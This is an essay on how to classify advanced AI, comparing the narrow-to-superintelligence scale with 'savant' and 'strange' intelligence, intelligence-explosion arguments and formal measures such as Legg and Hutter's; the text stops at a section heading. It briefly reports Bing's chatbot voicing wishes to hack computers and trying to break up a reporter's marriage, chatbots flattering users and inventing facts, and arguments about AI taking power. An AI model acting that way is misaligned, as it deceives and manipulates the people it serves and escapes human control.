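# Classifying Advanced AI by Kind: Savant Systems, Narrow Superhuman Systems and Superintelligence

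## The usual scale from narrow AI to superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems for tasks that require intelligence when people do them, such as recognising a face, playing chess or writing an essay. Writers on the subject usually rank these systems on a three-level scale. Narrow AI does one task or a few related tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) works at about the human level on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. People debating the dangers of AI often take this scale for granted. Several philosophers and AI researchers think it describes existing systems badly and propose sorting advanced systems by kind instead. Some want a separate category for systems far above humans in some abilities and below them in others.

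### The three rungs

Superintelligence, the top level of the scale, is the oldest of the three ideas. Wilks (2019) traces it to Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than its makers. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing, gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a passage that later writers quote, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he reasoned, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

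Narrow AI, the bottom rung of the scale, got its name by contrast with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher writing in 2026, dates the term AGI to the early 2000s, when people wanted a word for something unlike the software of the time, which read zip codes, detected credit card fraud or filtered spam. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil described such narrow systems as performing a specific function "at human levels or better". He expected narrow AI to "become less narrow" as engineers refined their methods and combined them into larger architectures. On this account, general intelligence is narrow AI that has widened. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Kurzweil in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) in order to criticise the scale. They point out that it oddly ranks Deep Blue below humans because the computer is narrow,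 even though it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

People agree least about AGI, the middle level of the scale. Toner's list of definitions includes one from Google DeepMind (at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks), one from OpenAI (highly autonomous and better than humans at most economically valuable work) and one from the researcher François Chollet (able to acquire new skills efficiently outside its training data). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with psychologists' test batteries for people. The wider vocabulary is also unsettled. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI.

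Superintelligence has a steadier meaning, largely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people "in practically every field", including creative science, social skills and wisdom. Companies and the scientific community did not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. So from the start, something very powerful but very uneven did not count as superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept the breadth condition with the phrase "virtually all domains of interest".

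Later definitions are more demanding. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives an intuitive description of superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish two levels in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A superhuman AI may still lose to top humans at a few tasks, while no person or group could compete with a superintelligent AI in any practically important domain.

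Chatbots fit none of the usual levels well. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) uses these levels and classifies generative AI, which includes chatbots, as narrow AI. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Schneider calls chatbots general intelligences because they combine material across topics and across text, images and voice. Toner lists public claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had already arrived, while other serious people put it a decade or more away. Toner explains this disagreement by saying that AI abilities are jagged, meaning strikingly uneven by human standards. If they had risen smoothly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, AI would have met all the competing definitions of AGI at roughly the same time.

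### Ranking and speed

The scale rests on the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this assumption the linear model. "Linear" refers only to the ranking, not to steady progress, so someone can accept the model whether they expect AI to improve slowly or explosively.

An intelligence explosion requires that systems can be ranked by intelligence. The usual graph plots intelligence against time, and if nobody can say which of two systems is more intelligent, the vertical axis has no meaning and there is no curve to draw. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gives the most careful version of Good's argument. He uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for those more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for those as far beyond that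 person as that person is beyond a mouse. If a system slightly more intelligent than its makers can always build a successor that improves on it by a similar margin, a long enough chain of successors reaches AI++. Chalmers acknowledges that these labels make sense only if intelligence exists as a property that can be compared between systems. In an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected that telling AI from AI+ requires a quantitative measure, and that intelligence is notoriously hard to measure.

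The argument also needs a scale that does more than rank machines. If each generation scores double the last (1, 2, 4, 8), growth is exponential. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each score keeps the machines in the same order but gives 0, 1, 2, 3, which is linear growth. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one on which it fails, so he restricts the argument to measures that match intuitive judgements of intelligence. The argument also depends on gains not shrinking too quickly. If a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

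Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors, then use them to design still faster ones. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years if physics allowed it. Machines could become faster in this way without becoming more intelligent. Computing power has natural units. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors (1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms) and get roughly a tenfold rise in "effective compute" each year. They leave open whether capabilities will also grow exponentially or only linearly.

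Chalmers shows that the explosion argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence, so rejecting the linear model doesn't defeat it. The argument can be based on any single capacity *G* that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more *G* can build systems with proportionately more again. Programming ability is the obvious candidate. If each generation multiplies *G* by a factor δ, then *n* generations multiply it by δⁿ, so with gains of 10% a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Some other capacity *H* will also rise without limit only if any given level of *H* is guaranteed once *G* is high enough. Chalmers finds this more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and calls the links non-trivial in every case. The revised argument assumes much less than the original, but its conclusion is also weaker, because it allows for programming and the abilities that go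 along with it to undergo runaway improvement while other abilities lag far behind.

### Skill, generality and autonomy

One problem with the scale is that it merges three properties. Skill is how well a system does a given task. Generality is the range of tasks and situations a system can handle. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without human direction.

A chess engine has superhuman skill but almost no generality. Google's AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi, so it is somewhat more general than the chess computer Deep Blue, but as Chilson and Schwitzgebel put it, no chess program could find its way to city hall. AlphaZero also has little autonomy, since it picks its own moves but only in a game that someone else has set up. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has even less. It predicts a protein's likely three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks,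 which no biologist can do by inspection, but researchers decide which protein to submit and what to do with the answer. Self-driving software, by contrast, acts on its own for long stretches, but at a task that millions of people do well enough.

A 2026 chatbot can handle a wider range of tasks than any of these. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems of this period have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check; translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks; and found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. OpenAI reported both the mathematics and the security work, and its chatbot ChatGPT also answers everyday questions, such as those about recipes. Abilities remain uneven across tasks. *A Definition of AGI*,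 which scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, describes current AIs as narrower than well-educated humans overall "but far smarter on some specific tasks", and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports poor scores for long-term memory storage on the same framework. Those scores date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

The chatbot's autonomy depends heavily on how people set it up. The same model can answer a single question and stop, or work for days as an agent, a program that plans and takes a long series of actions towards a goal. These two uses belong at different positions on the scale.

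Definitions often include autonomy without justification. *The economic alignment problem* presents the three rungs as "levels of capability", yet only its superintelligence can potentially set its own goals. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires autonomy, while Google DeepMind's does not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, notes that the approach based on human test batteries leaves out autonomous agency, and never states whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. Good distinguished intelligence from autonomy more clearly than many of his successors. In the fuller text of his famous passage, available in an extract on the e-book site Bookmate, he calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that humans need make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it, so he evidently did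 not think that intelligence determined whether a machine would obey.

The difference between intelligence and autonomy matters because people who fear losing control of AI are worried about what a system might do on its own initiative. A machine could in principle outthink everyone on every subject and do nothing except answer questions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that powerful AIs will probably pursue goals stubbornly, because doing so is useful for a wide range of tasks. That may be right, but it is a prediction that intelligence and autonomy will occur together, and defining superintelligence as autonomous can't establish it.

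Skill and generality are easier to separate, and published schemes such as *Levels of AGI* already give each its own axis. However, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead of how general it is.

### Sorting by kind

Sorting by kind groups systems by their pattern of abilities, whereas ranking compares only their total ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes scoring each system on ten cognitive faculties and comparing the results with those of a sample of people. A system that beats the median person on all ten ranks higher however the faculties are weighted. If a system is far ahead on seven and behind on three, whether it ranks above the median person depends on the weights. Its pattern of strengths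 and weaknesses does not, and for many purposes, such as deciding what to trust the system with, users need to know that pattern.

Specialised superhuman systems and savant systems are easy to confuse, and writers often give both the same name. A specialised superhuman system, such as a chess engine, is built for a single task or a small family of tasks and is better at it than any human. A savant system, in Schneider's sense, works across many domains, with some abilities far above the human level and some clearly below it; Schneider has chatbots in mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel first introduce savant AI as superhuman "in restricted applications" and far below humans elsewhere, which fits Deep Blue as well as ChatGPT, though they later make clear that they mean broader systems. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, follow Bostrom in allowing for "domain-specific" superintelligences and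 give Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples, so the same chess program can count as narrow AI in one book and as a kind of superintelligence in another.

Outside its area of strength, a specialised system lacks most abilities, whereas a savant system has poor versions of them that people may use without noticing the weakness. A chess engine asked for legal advice produces nothing, because it has no way to take in the question. A chatbot will attempt almost anything, and its weak answers can look just like its strong ones.

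Are specialised superhuman systems and savant systems separate kinds from superintelligence, or only earlier points on the way to it? And do the risks differ from kind to kind? Even if a savant system is a distinct kind, it might share the worst dangers of a superintelligence, for instance if its superhuman skill were programming and Chalmers's revised argument held. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI need not reach superintelligence to cause human extinction.

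Philosophical argument and formal theory help assess whether one scale could fit all systems, and test scores help assess whether it fits existing systems. Evidence about the risks of specialised and savant systems comes from experiments and reports of actual harm. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so claims about its risks rest on argument, expert opinion and extrapolation from weaker systems.

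## Philosophical arguments for a separate category of savant systems

Two papers make most of the philosophical case for treating savant systems as a separate category. Schneider finished the first, *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, in January 2025, and it appeared online a year later. The paper is mainly about the possible merging of AI services and their users into a planet-wide "global brain", but its argument begins with a premise about individual systems, where she introduces savant systems. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopted her category, defended it at greater length and added two concepts of their own, familiar and strange intelligence.

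### Skipping the human level

Schneider starts from what she calls the Standard View, on which an intelligence explosion follows once AI reaches human-level general intelligence, and humanity may have only one chance to make sure that the resulting superintelligence shares human values. She accepts that there may be only one chance, but denies that AI must first reach the human level in the sense of becoming a strict AGI, her term for a machine whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. This definition concerns only behaviour, so a strict AGI could run on algorithms quite unlike anything in a brain.

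Schneider sees in today's chatbots a modest kind of general intelligence, which dogs and octopuses share and which includes responding flexibly to goals and new situations. This does not make chatbots strict AGIs, because their abilities and failings differ from those of people. No person can find ten quotations defining AGI in milliseconds or write a ten-page paper in seconds. Normal adults also do not routinely invent facts, or behave as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in February 2023, when it wrote that it wanted to hack into computers and tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Schneider also lists among chatbots' failings their tendency to agree with their users and the biases they pick up from training data. People have different failings, such as a working memory that holds only three to seven items.

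If engineers repaired all of the chatbot's deficits, it still wouldn't be a strict AGI, because its speed and recall would be superhuman. To make it one, they would have to remove those skills, and Schneider sees no reason why any designer would "tamp down" a superhuman ability to satisfy a definition. So a savant system that keeps improving could become a superintelligence without ever having been a strict AGI. Schneider does not insist that this will happen, since AI might remain poor at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality and stay a savant system. Her umbrella term, hyperintelligence, covers both outcomes.

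She therefore warns that people who expect a human-like machine to come first may look at a chatbot's silly mistakes, conclude that superintelligence is far away, and miss a development already under way.

The argument works against strict AGI, but strict AGI is unusually demanding. Google DeepMind's definition sets only a minimum, so superhuman recall doesn't disqualify a system, and the repaired chatbot would count as an AGI on its way to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a related point by analogy with climbing a mountain. Everyone who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but they may take different paths. Similarly, a system could pass through an overall human level with a very unhuman mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Someone who believes in a single scale of intelligence can therefore accept everything Schneider says about strict AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel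 have a different reason for rejecting the scale, which is that any way of weighing abilities against one another is arbitrary.

Schneider's warning holds up better than her argument if AGI is defined more loosely, as human-level performance on most tasks. Even under that definition, a few conspicuous failures can persuade people that a system is nowhere near AGI when it is already far better than they are at something dangerous.

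### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define a savant system as one with at least one ability above the standard of strict AGI and some below it. They describe such systems as broader than ordinary narrow AI but narrower than humans, though they add that this depends on how one counts domains. A superintelligence with no significant deficits compared with humans would not be a savant system.

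Chilson and Schwitzgebel would also like to replace the question "how intelligent is it?" with "how much does it think like us?" They describe an intelligence as more familiar or more strange depending on how closely it resembles ours. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it also uses the same mental processes. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only outward familiarity. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI, which has no evolutionary history or bodily needs in common with any animal, is the strangest intelligence people have met. These terms are openly human-centred, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to a scale that is presented as objective but rewards whatever humans do well.

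The idea of strange intelligence goes back at least to Schwitzgebel's blog post *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023). Schwitzgebel credits the idea to Chilson's unpublished work and notes that others had used the phrase before. He also explains why we should expect strangeness. The world is too complicated for any limited mind to work out exactly, so every mind relies on shortcuts. A machine built differently from a brain will take different shortcuts, and so will succeed and fail in different places. For example, in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat a world champion four games to one with moves that experts found bizarre, but in the game it lost, it made mistakes typical of simple computer programs.

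This explains why AI makes unusual mistakes, but it doesn't show that AI must be worse than people at anything. A system could fail in ways no human would and still fail less often than humans at every task, which would make it both strange and superintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel nevertheless predict that people will keep some advantages as long as human and AI architectures differ, and they think a general superintelligence is much less likely than a system with lasting gaps. These claims depend on the further premise that more data and training won't close the gaps. They mention limits in data and optimisation but don't argue for this premise in detail.

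*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates four ways in which an AI might be strange, or alien: its abilities may be unlike ours, it may have goals we didn't intend, it may produce ideas we were unlikely to think of, or it may rely internally on distinctions for which we have no concepts. The first concerns outward behaviour, while the last concerns only how the AI works internally. A chatbot whose test scores looked just like a human's could still be alien in the last sense, but it would not be a savant system.

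Schwitzgebel has since applied the same caution to other subjects. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (2026), posted two weeks after the short version of the joint paper, he warns against assuming that a conscious AI would have a single, unified stream of experience just because people seem to have one. In *Strange Intelligence*, a draft on ethics, he imagines AI persons who can divide and merge at will, and others who benefit greatly from harming people. Such beings would break assumptions that ordinary moral thinking depends on. Neither piece gives new evidence that savant systems are a distinct kind.

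### The trouble with "human-level"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people lower their opinion of a task once a machine can do it, as happened with chess. It is vague because nobody can say how far a given strength makes up for a given weakness. It may be unprincipled because humans are only one species among many. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they cannot spell, so one could just as well measure AI against apes. Humans learn language easily and find abstract logic hard, so an AI judged by a human standard must be good at language but can be poor at abstract logic.

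*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an older satire dated April 1, mocks this style of argument with seven joke proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight or volume, and any future machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. But people have built ships and many other machines larger than themselves, despite the vagueness of "large". The newsletter essay *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* applies the joke to AI. A growing child eventually becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, even though nobody can name the day it happens.

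The satire refutes the argument that machines can't overtake people because "human-level" is vague. It has less force against the savant category. In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues concede that some machines exceed human size "in narrow dimensions" and give lamp posts as an example. A lamp post is taller than a person but much thinner, so for most purposes it is more useful to know both measurements than to ask whether it is larger overall. A savant system is similarly uneven, whereas a superintelligence is more like the ship, which exceeds people in every dimension.

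A more awkward problem is that the savant category relies on the human standard that Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticise. They define a savant system as one that is above strict AGI in some ways and below it in others, and strict AGI means matching a normal human. If the human standard shifts, so does the line between a deficit and an ordinary limitation. The category is still usable as long as its users explain why they chose the baseline. Comparing a system with people makes obvious sense for an employer who wants it to do a person's job, but much less sense as a measure of intelligence as such.

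### Mistakes no person would make

Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, show how this affects testing. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and others described how to alter a picture so slightly that people notice no difference but the classifier reliably mislabels it. Some critics took these adversarial images as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. One group compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that looks convincing only from the usual viewpoint.

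Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the interpretation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to altered pictures because the alterations change features that classifiers can detect and people cannot. On this interpretation, classifiers are responding reasonably to something real, by a method unlike ours. People have comparable blind spots, such as optical illusions, and we don't take these as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

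They conclude that testers cannot judge whether a system has broad ability from one absurd error or one excellent result. If ability lay on a single scale, an error such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle might show that a system lacks broad ability, because a system that fails something so easy would have to rank low. A high IQ score may go along with other abilities in people, but a language model with the same score may lack them.

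Both lessons seem right, but the defence of the classifiers goes too far if it implies that a consistent method is a sound one. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. The network was responding consistently to a real feature of the data, but this is a poor way to recognise cancer, and it would go wrong in any clinic that photographed every lesion with a ruler. An alien method may be as good as ours or a fluke of the training data, and people can only tell which by testing the system on new cases.

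The lessons also apply only to isolated results, because a hundred related failures are much better evidence than one. In 2025 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems (for example, that five of the kiwis in a basket were smaller than average), and every model they tested did substantially worse. This reveals a weakness that matters to anyone relying on those models' arithmetic, though it isn't enough to show that the models lacked general intelligence.

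### The word "savant"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have reservations about Schneider's label because it appears to allude to savant syndrome, an informal name for the combination of a cognitive or developmental disability with an extraordinary skill. The best-known example is Kim Peek, on whom *Rain Man* was based, and some other savants can name the weekday of any date over several centuries. Many autistic people find the idea of savant syndrome deeply problematic. The term replaced the offensive "idiot savant", a stereotype often applied to autistic people, although many savants are not autistic and many highly able autistic people have no significant cognitive deficit. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Joseph Straus's proposal to regard such abilities as part of normal human variation rather than as a medical oddity. They still use "savant system" for Schneider's category, but their own terms,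 "familiar" and "strange", do not refer to disability.

The word "savant" also makes the category's scope unclear, because it suggests one brilliant skill and weakness elsewhere, and some authors use it that way. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) defines a savant as any computing system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, and counts a pocket calculator as one. Sotos's savants are therefore mostly specialised superhuman systems.

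### Hard cases

Taken on its own, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's one-sentence definition of savant systems would also include calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and below the human standard at everything else. It would include chess engines for the same reason. The category is meant for broader systems, so the definition has to require generality.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* denies that humans have general intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that no general intelligence exists, artificial or natural (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* replies that real people have little of any of these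 and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The savant category requires only that systems differ in their degree of generality, so it can be used whichever side is right. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the site for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that humans cannot learn everything but says they are still immensely more general than Deep Blue. Chatbots are also far more general than Deep Blue. But if generality is a matter of degree, there will be borderline systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that there is no sharp break between narrow and general, so requiring generality excludes the calculator but doesn't draw an exact line between specialised and savant systems. People will have to judge where the savant category begins between a program that plays three board games and one that discusses any topic.

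A dolphin easily meets the generality requirement if dogs and octopuses do. It is far better than any human at echolocation and far worse at arithmetic. Apart from not being a machine, it satisfies every condition for a savant system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use dolphins to make the reverse point, that a dolphin could just as unfairly blame people for being incompetent in the sea. Humans would be the savants on a list of abilities drawn up by dolphins. The category therefore describes how one broad intelligence looks to another with different strengths, which is not peculiar to AI. One can limit the term to machines for convenience, but the dolphin example shows that the unevenness depends partly on who wrote the list of abilities.

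If savant systems are defined by comparison with a normal adult, Magnus Carlsen counts as one. He is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, and he is presumably worse than a normal adult at something. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* argues that Carlsen is bad at chess, because the best programs are so much better, and that people call him good only because humans in general are worse. The simplest remedy is to require a savant system to surpass every human in at least one skill. This excludes Carlsen but still includes chatbots, which write faster than any human.

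The remedy has a drawback. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) observes that one person can learn only a small subset of domains and that people can't combine their abilities in one mind, whereas an AI could in principle have them all. A system could be as good as a competent professional in fifty fields and better than the best professional in none, a combination no living person has. This system is superhuman only if breadth counts as an ability. A category that counts only separate skills would therefore exclude it, even though employers and governments would care a great deal about its breadth.

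In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue for a different label, general intelligence. We credit individual people with general intelligence even though they excel in some domains and fall short in others, and the paper concludes that, by the same standard, current language models already have it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues agree that a calculator does not. Their account of the facts is close to Schneider's, but she would add that these models are not strict AGIs, while they see no need for such a demanding standard.

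Several philosophers replied in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous news item about the article. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines AGI by what humans can do but later dismisses a requirement for bodily skills as human-centred. Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by outputs. He argued that a large enough table of stored answers could give all the right replies without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. If Maudlin is right, a chatbot's superhuman performance does not establish superhuman intelligence. This may make little difference to the risk, since a harmful chemical recipe works just as well if it came from a table.

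### How large a deficit has to be

A system might beat the best specialists at everything except telling whether a melon is ripe by tapping it. Under a literal reading of the definition, it would be a savant system, though almost anyone would call it a superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel exclude this case by requiring *significant* deficits, and Bostrom allows for it by including the word "virtually" in his definition of superintelligence, but neither specifies how large a deficit a superintelligence can have. Sotos illustrates superintelligence with a diagram of twenty domains in which the machine exceeds humans in all but three. That label seems reasonable if the three are, say, chess, juggling and wine tasting, but the machine is a savant system if they are long-term planning, understanding other people and noticing one's own mistakes.

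Counting domains is therefore inadequate, and which deficits are significant depends on the purpose of the classification. A doctor who consults a chatbot has reason to worry about even occasional invented facts, but someone asking whether an AI could take power from humanity should worry about different things. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* points out that chimpanzees still beat people at a few mental tasks, yet survive only because humans let them. A commenter on the essay predicts that even very capable AIs will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb, but that systems in control of their own work will learn to avoid such tasks, as people turn on the lights when entering a dark room. The commenter still expects a system attempting something really big to run into trouble because of its weaknesses. That would make an AI catastrophe look odder than in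 most stories, but would not rule it out.

A person can also supply the abilities a system lacks. Sotos describes a person working with savant software as a single unit that is at least human-level in every domain and superhuman in a few. A deficit that any willing human can make up for does little to limit the pair, so it may be serious when the software works alone but hardly matter when a person uses it as a tool.

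### What measurement has to settle

We can see without test scores that one system can combine great skill with serious weakness, and that a machine could become superintelligent without first resembling a person. But whether the savant category is useful depends on facts about actual systems, above all on how strongly their abilities correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the correlations to be so weak that any single score omits most of the information. If they turned out to be strong, one number would describe most systems well enough, and savant systems would be rare exceptions or a passing stage.

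The Yale Review points out that tests written for humans assume the test-taker hasn't memorised large parts of the internet, so a model's high score may reflect questions that were in its training data. Psychologists who study babies and animals can't take a right answer at face value either. They spend years learning to design control experiments, which rule out other explanations for a success, but AI researchers don't yet generally use such experiments.

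## Formal theory on whether intelligence fits one scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that anyone can rank all minds on one scale without making arbitrary choices. The most serious attempt to do so is a formula that the computer scientists Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It gives every possible agent, from a program that acts at random to a superintelligence, a score between 0 and 1.

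### A score across all environments

Legg and Hutter start by informally defining intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes actions in an environment, which responds with observations and a reward, a number measuring how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

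The formula adds up the agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit, so an environment ten bits more complex than another counts about a thousandth as much. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

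Some environments have to count more than others because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights ensure that an agent that predicts simple patterns does well on average. The No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to this weighted average because it concerns averages that count all problems equally.

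Deep Blue plays superb chess but gets a very low score, because chess is a complex environment with a tiny weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats whatever worked best. This program scores higher because it can exploit some pattern in almost any environment. It would have little commercial value, so the score measures breadth of learning rather than usefulness.

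AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far, treats simpler ones as more likely, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, nor could one calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) investigated whether an approximation could serve as a practical test.

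### Superintelligence on a continuum

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure to support their view that machine intelligence forms a continuum from AGI through superintelligence to AIXI. They place AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They require a superintelligence to be superhuman in virtually all domains of human interest, which excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo.

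Genewein and colleagues set a numerical threshold for superintelligence. They compare it with a fixed human baseline, because people become more capable as their technology improves and could in principle match any superintelligence by first building one of their own. The baseline is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of a research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such groups by about ten times in speed or quality. A system that matched human experts at everything without surpassing them at anything would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

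Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter measure as background for definitions that compare machines with people domain by domain. They don't say what score on the measure would make a system an AGI or a superintelligence. They also accept that the ability profiles of real systems may be jagged by human standards, even if the theoretical measure rises smoothly with computing power. Under their definitions, a huge lead in mathematics would not make up for serious weakness at planning, though it might in a weighted sum.

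Comparing AIXI with a finished chatbot is also unfair, because AIXI is a method of learning. As Genewein and colleagues point out, it should be compared with the chatbot's architecture and training method. Even then, a specialised method may do better than AIXI on any particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to do better only when the tests cover a broad enough range of tasks.

### Weights and dominance

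Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence in nearly the same words as Legg and Hutter, but they object to summing performance across goals and environments. They see no non-arbitrary way to list all possible goals and environments and decide how much each should count. They argue that if Model X scores a system's intelligence at 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

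For example, suppose that intelligence consists of three abilities, each given a hypothetical score from 0 to 100.

| System | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights ½, ¼, ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 95 | 40 | 20 | 51.7 | 62.5 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| C | 99 | 90 | 85 | 91.3 | 93.3 |

With equal weights, B beats A by 55 to 51.7. If the first ability counts for half and the others for a quarter each, A beats B by 62.5 to 55. More generally, suppose the second and third abilities split the remaining weight equally. Then A ranks above B if the first ability has more than about 38% of the weight and below the human if it has less than about 31%, and reasonable people could disagree about the weight by that much.

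System C ranks first under any weights because it has the highest score on every ability. One system dominates another when it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. The dominant system has the higher weighted average under any set of positive weights. If two systems have different profiles and neither dominates, each is better on some ability, and giving nearly all the weight to that ability ranks that system higher. So one system dominates another exactly when every set of positive weights ranks it higher. Dominance doesn't require the abilities to have comparable units, since it depends only on which system is better at each.

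Superintelligence can therefore be defined without a single scale, as a system that dominates humans by a wide margin. C meets this definition, but B does not, because it dominates the human by only five points. Neither a savant system such as A nor the human dominates the other, because A is ahead on one ability and the human on the other two. The same is true of a chess engine, so the savant category still needs its separate requirement of generality.

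Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, similarly calls an AGI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game and the human never outperforms it in any. Ismail also requires that experts not judge its play below average in any game. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defines AGI itself in a similar way, as the point when people can no longer identify ways in which AI is less capable than they are. Read strictly, such definitions set a standard by which even humans don't dominate chimpanzees, so a workable version needs some allowance for minor deficits, like the word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition.

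### The choice of reference machine

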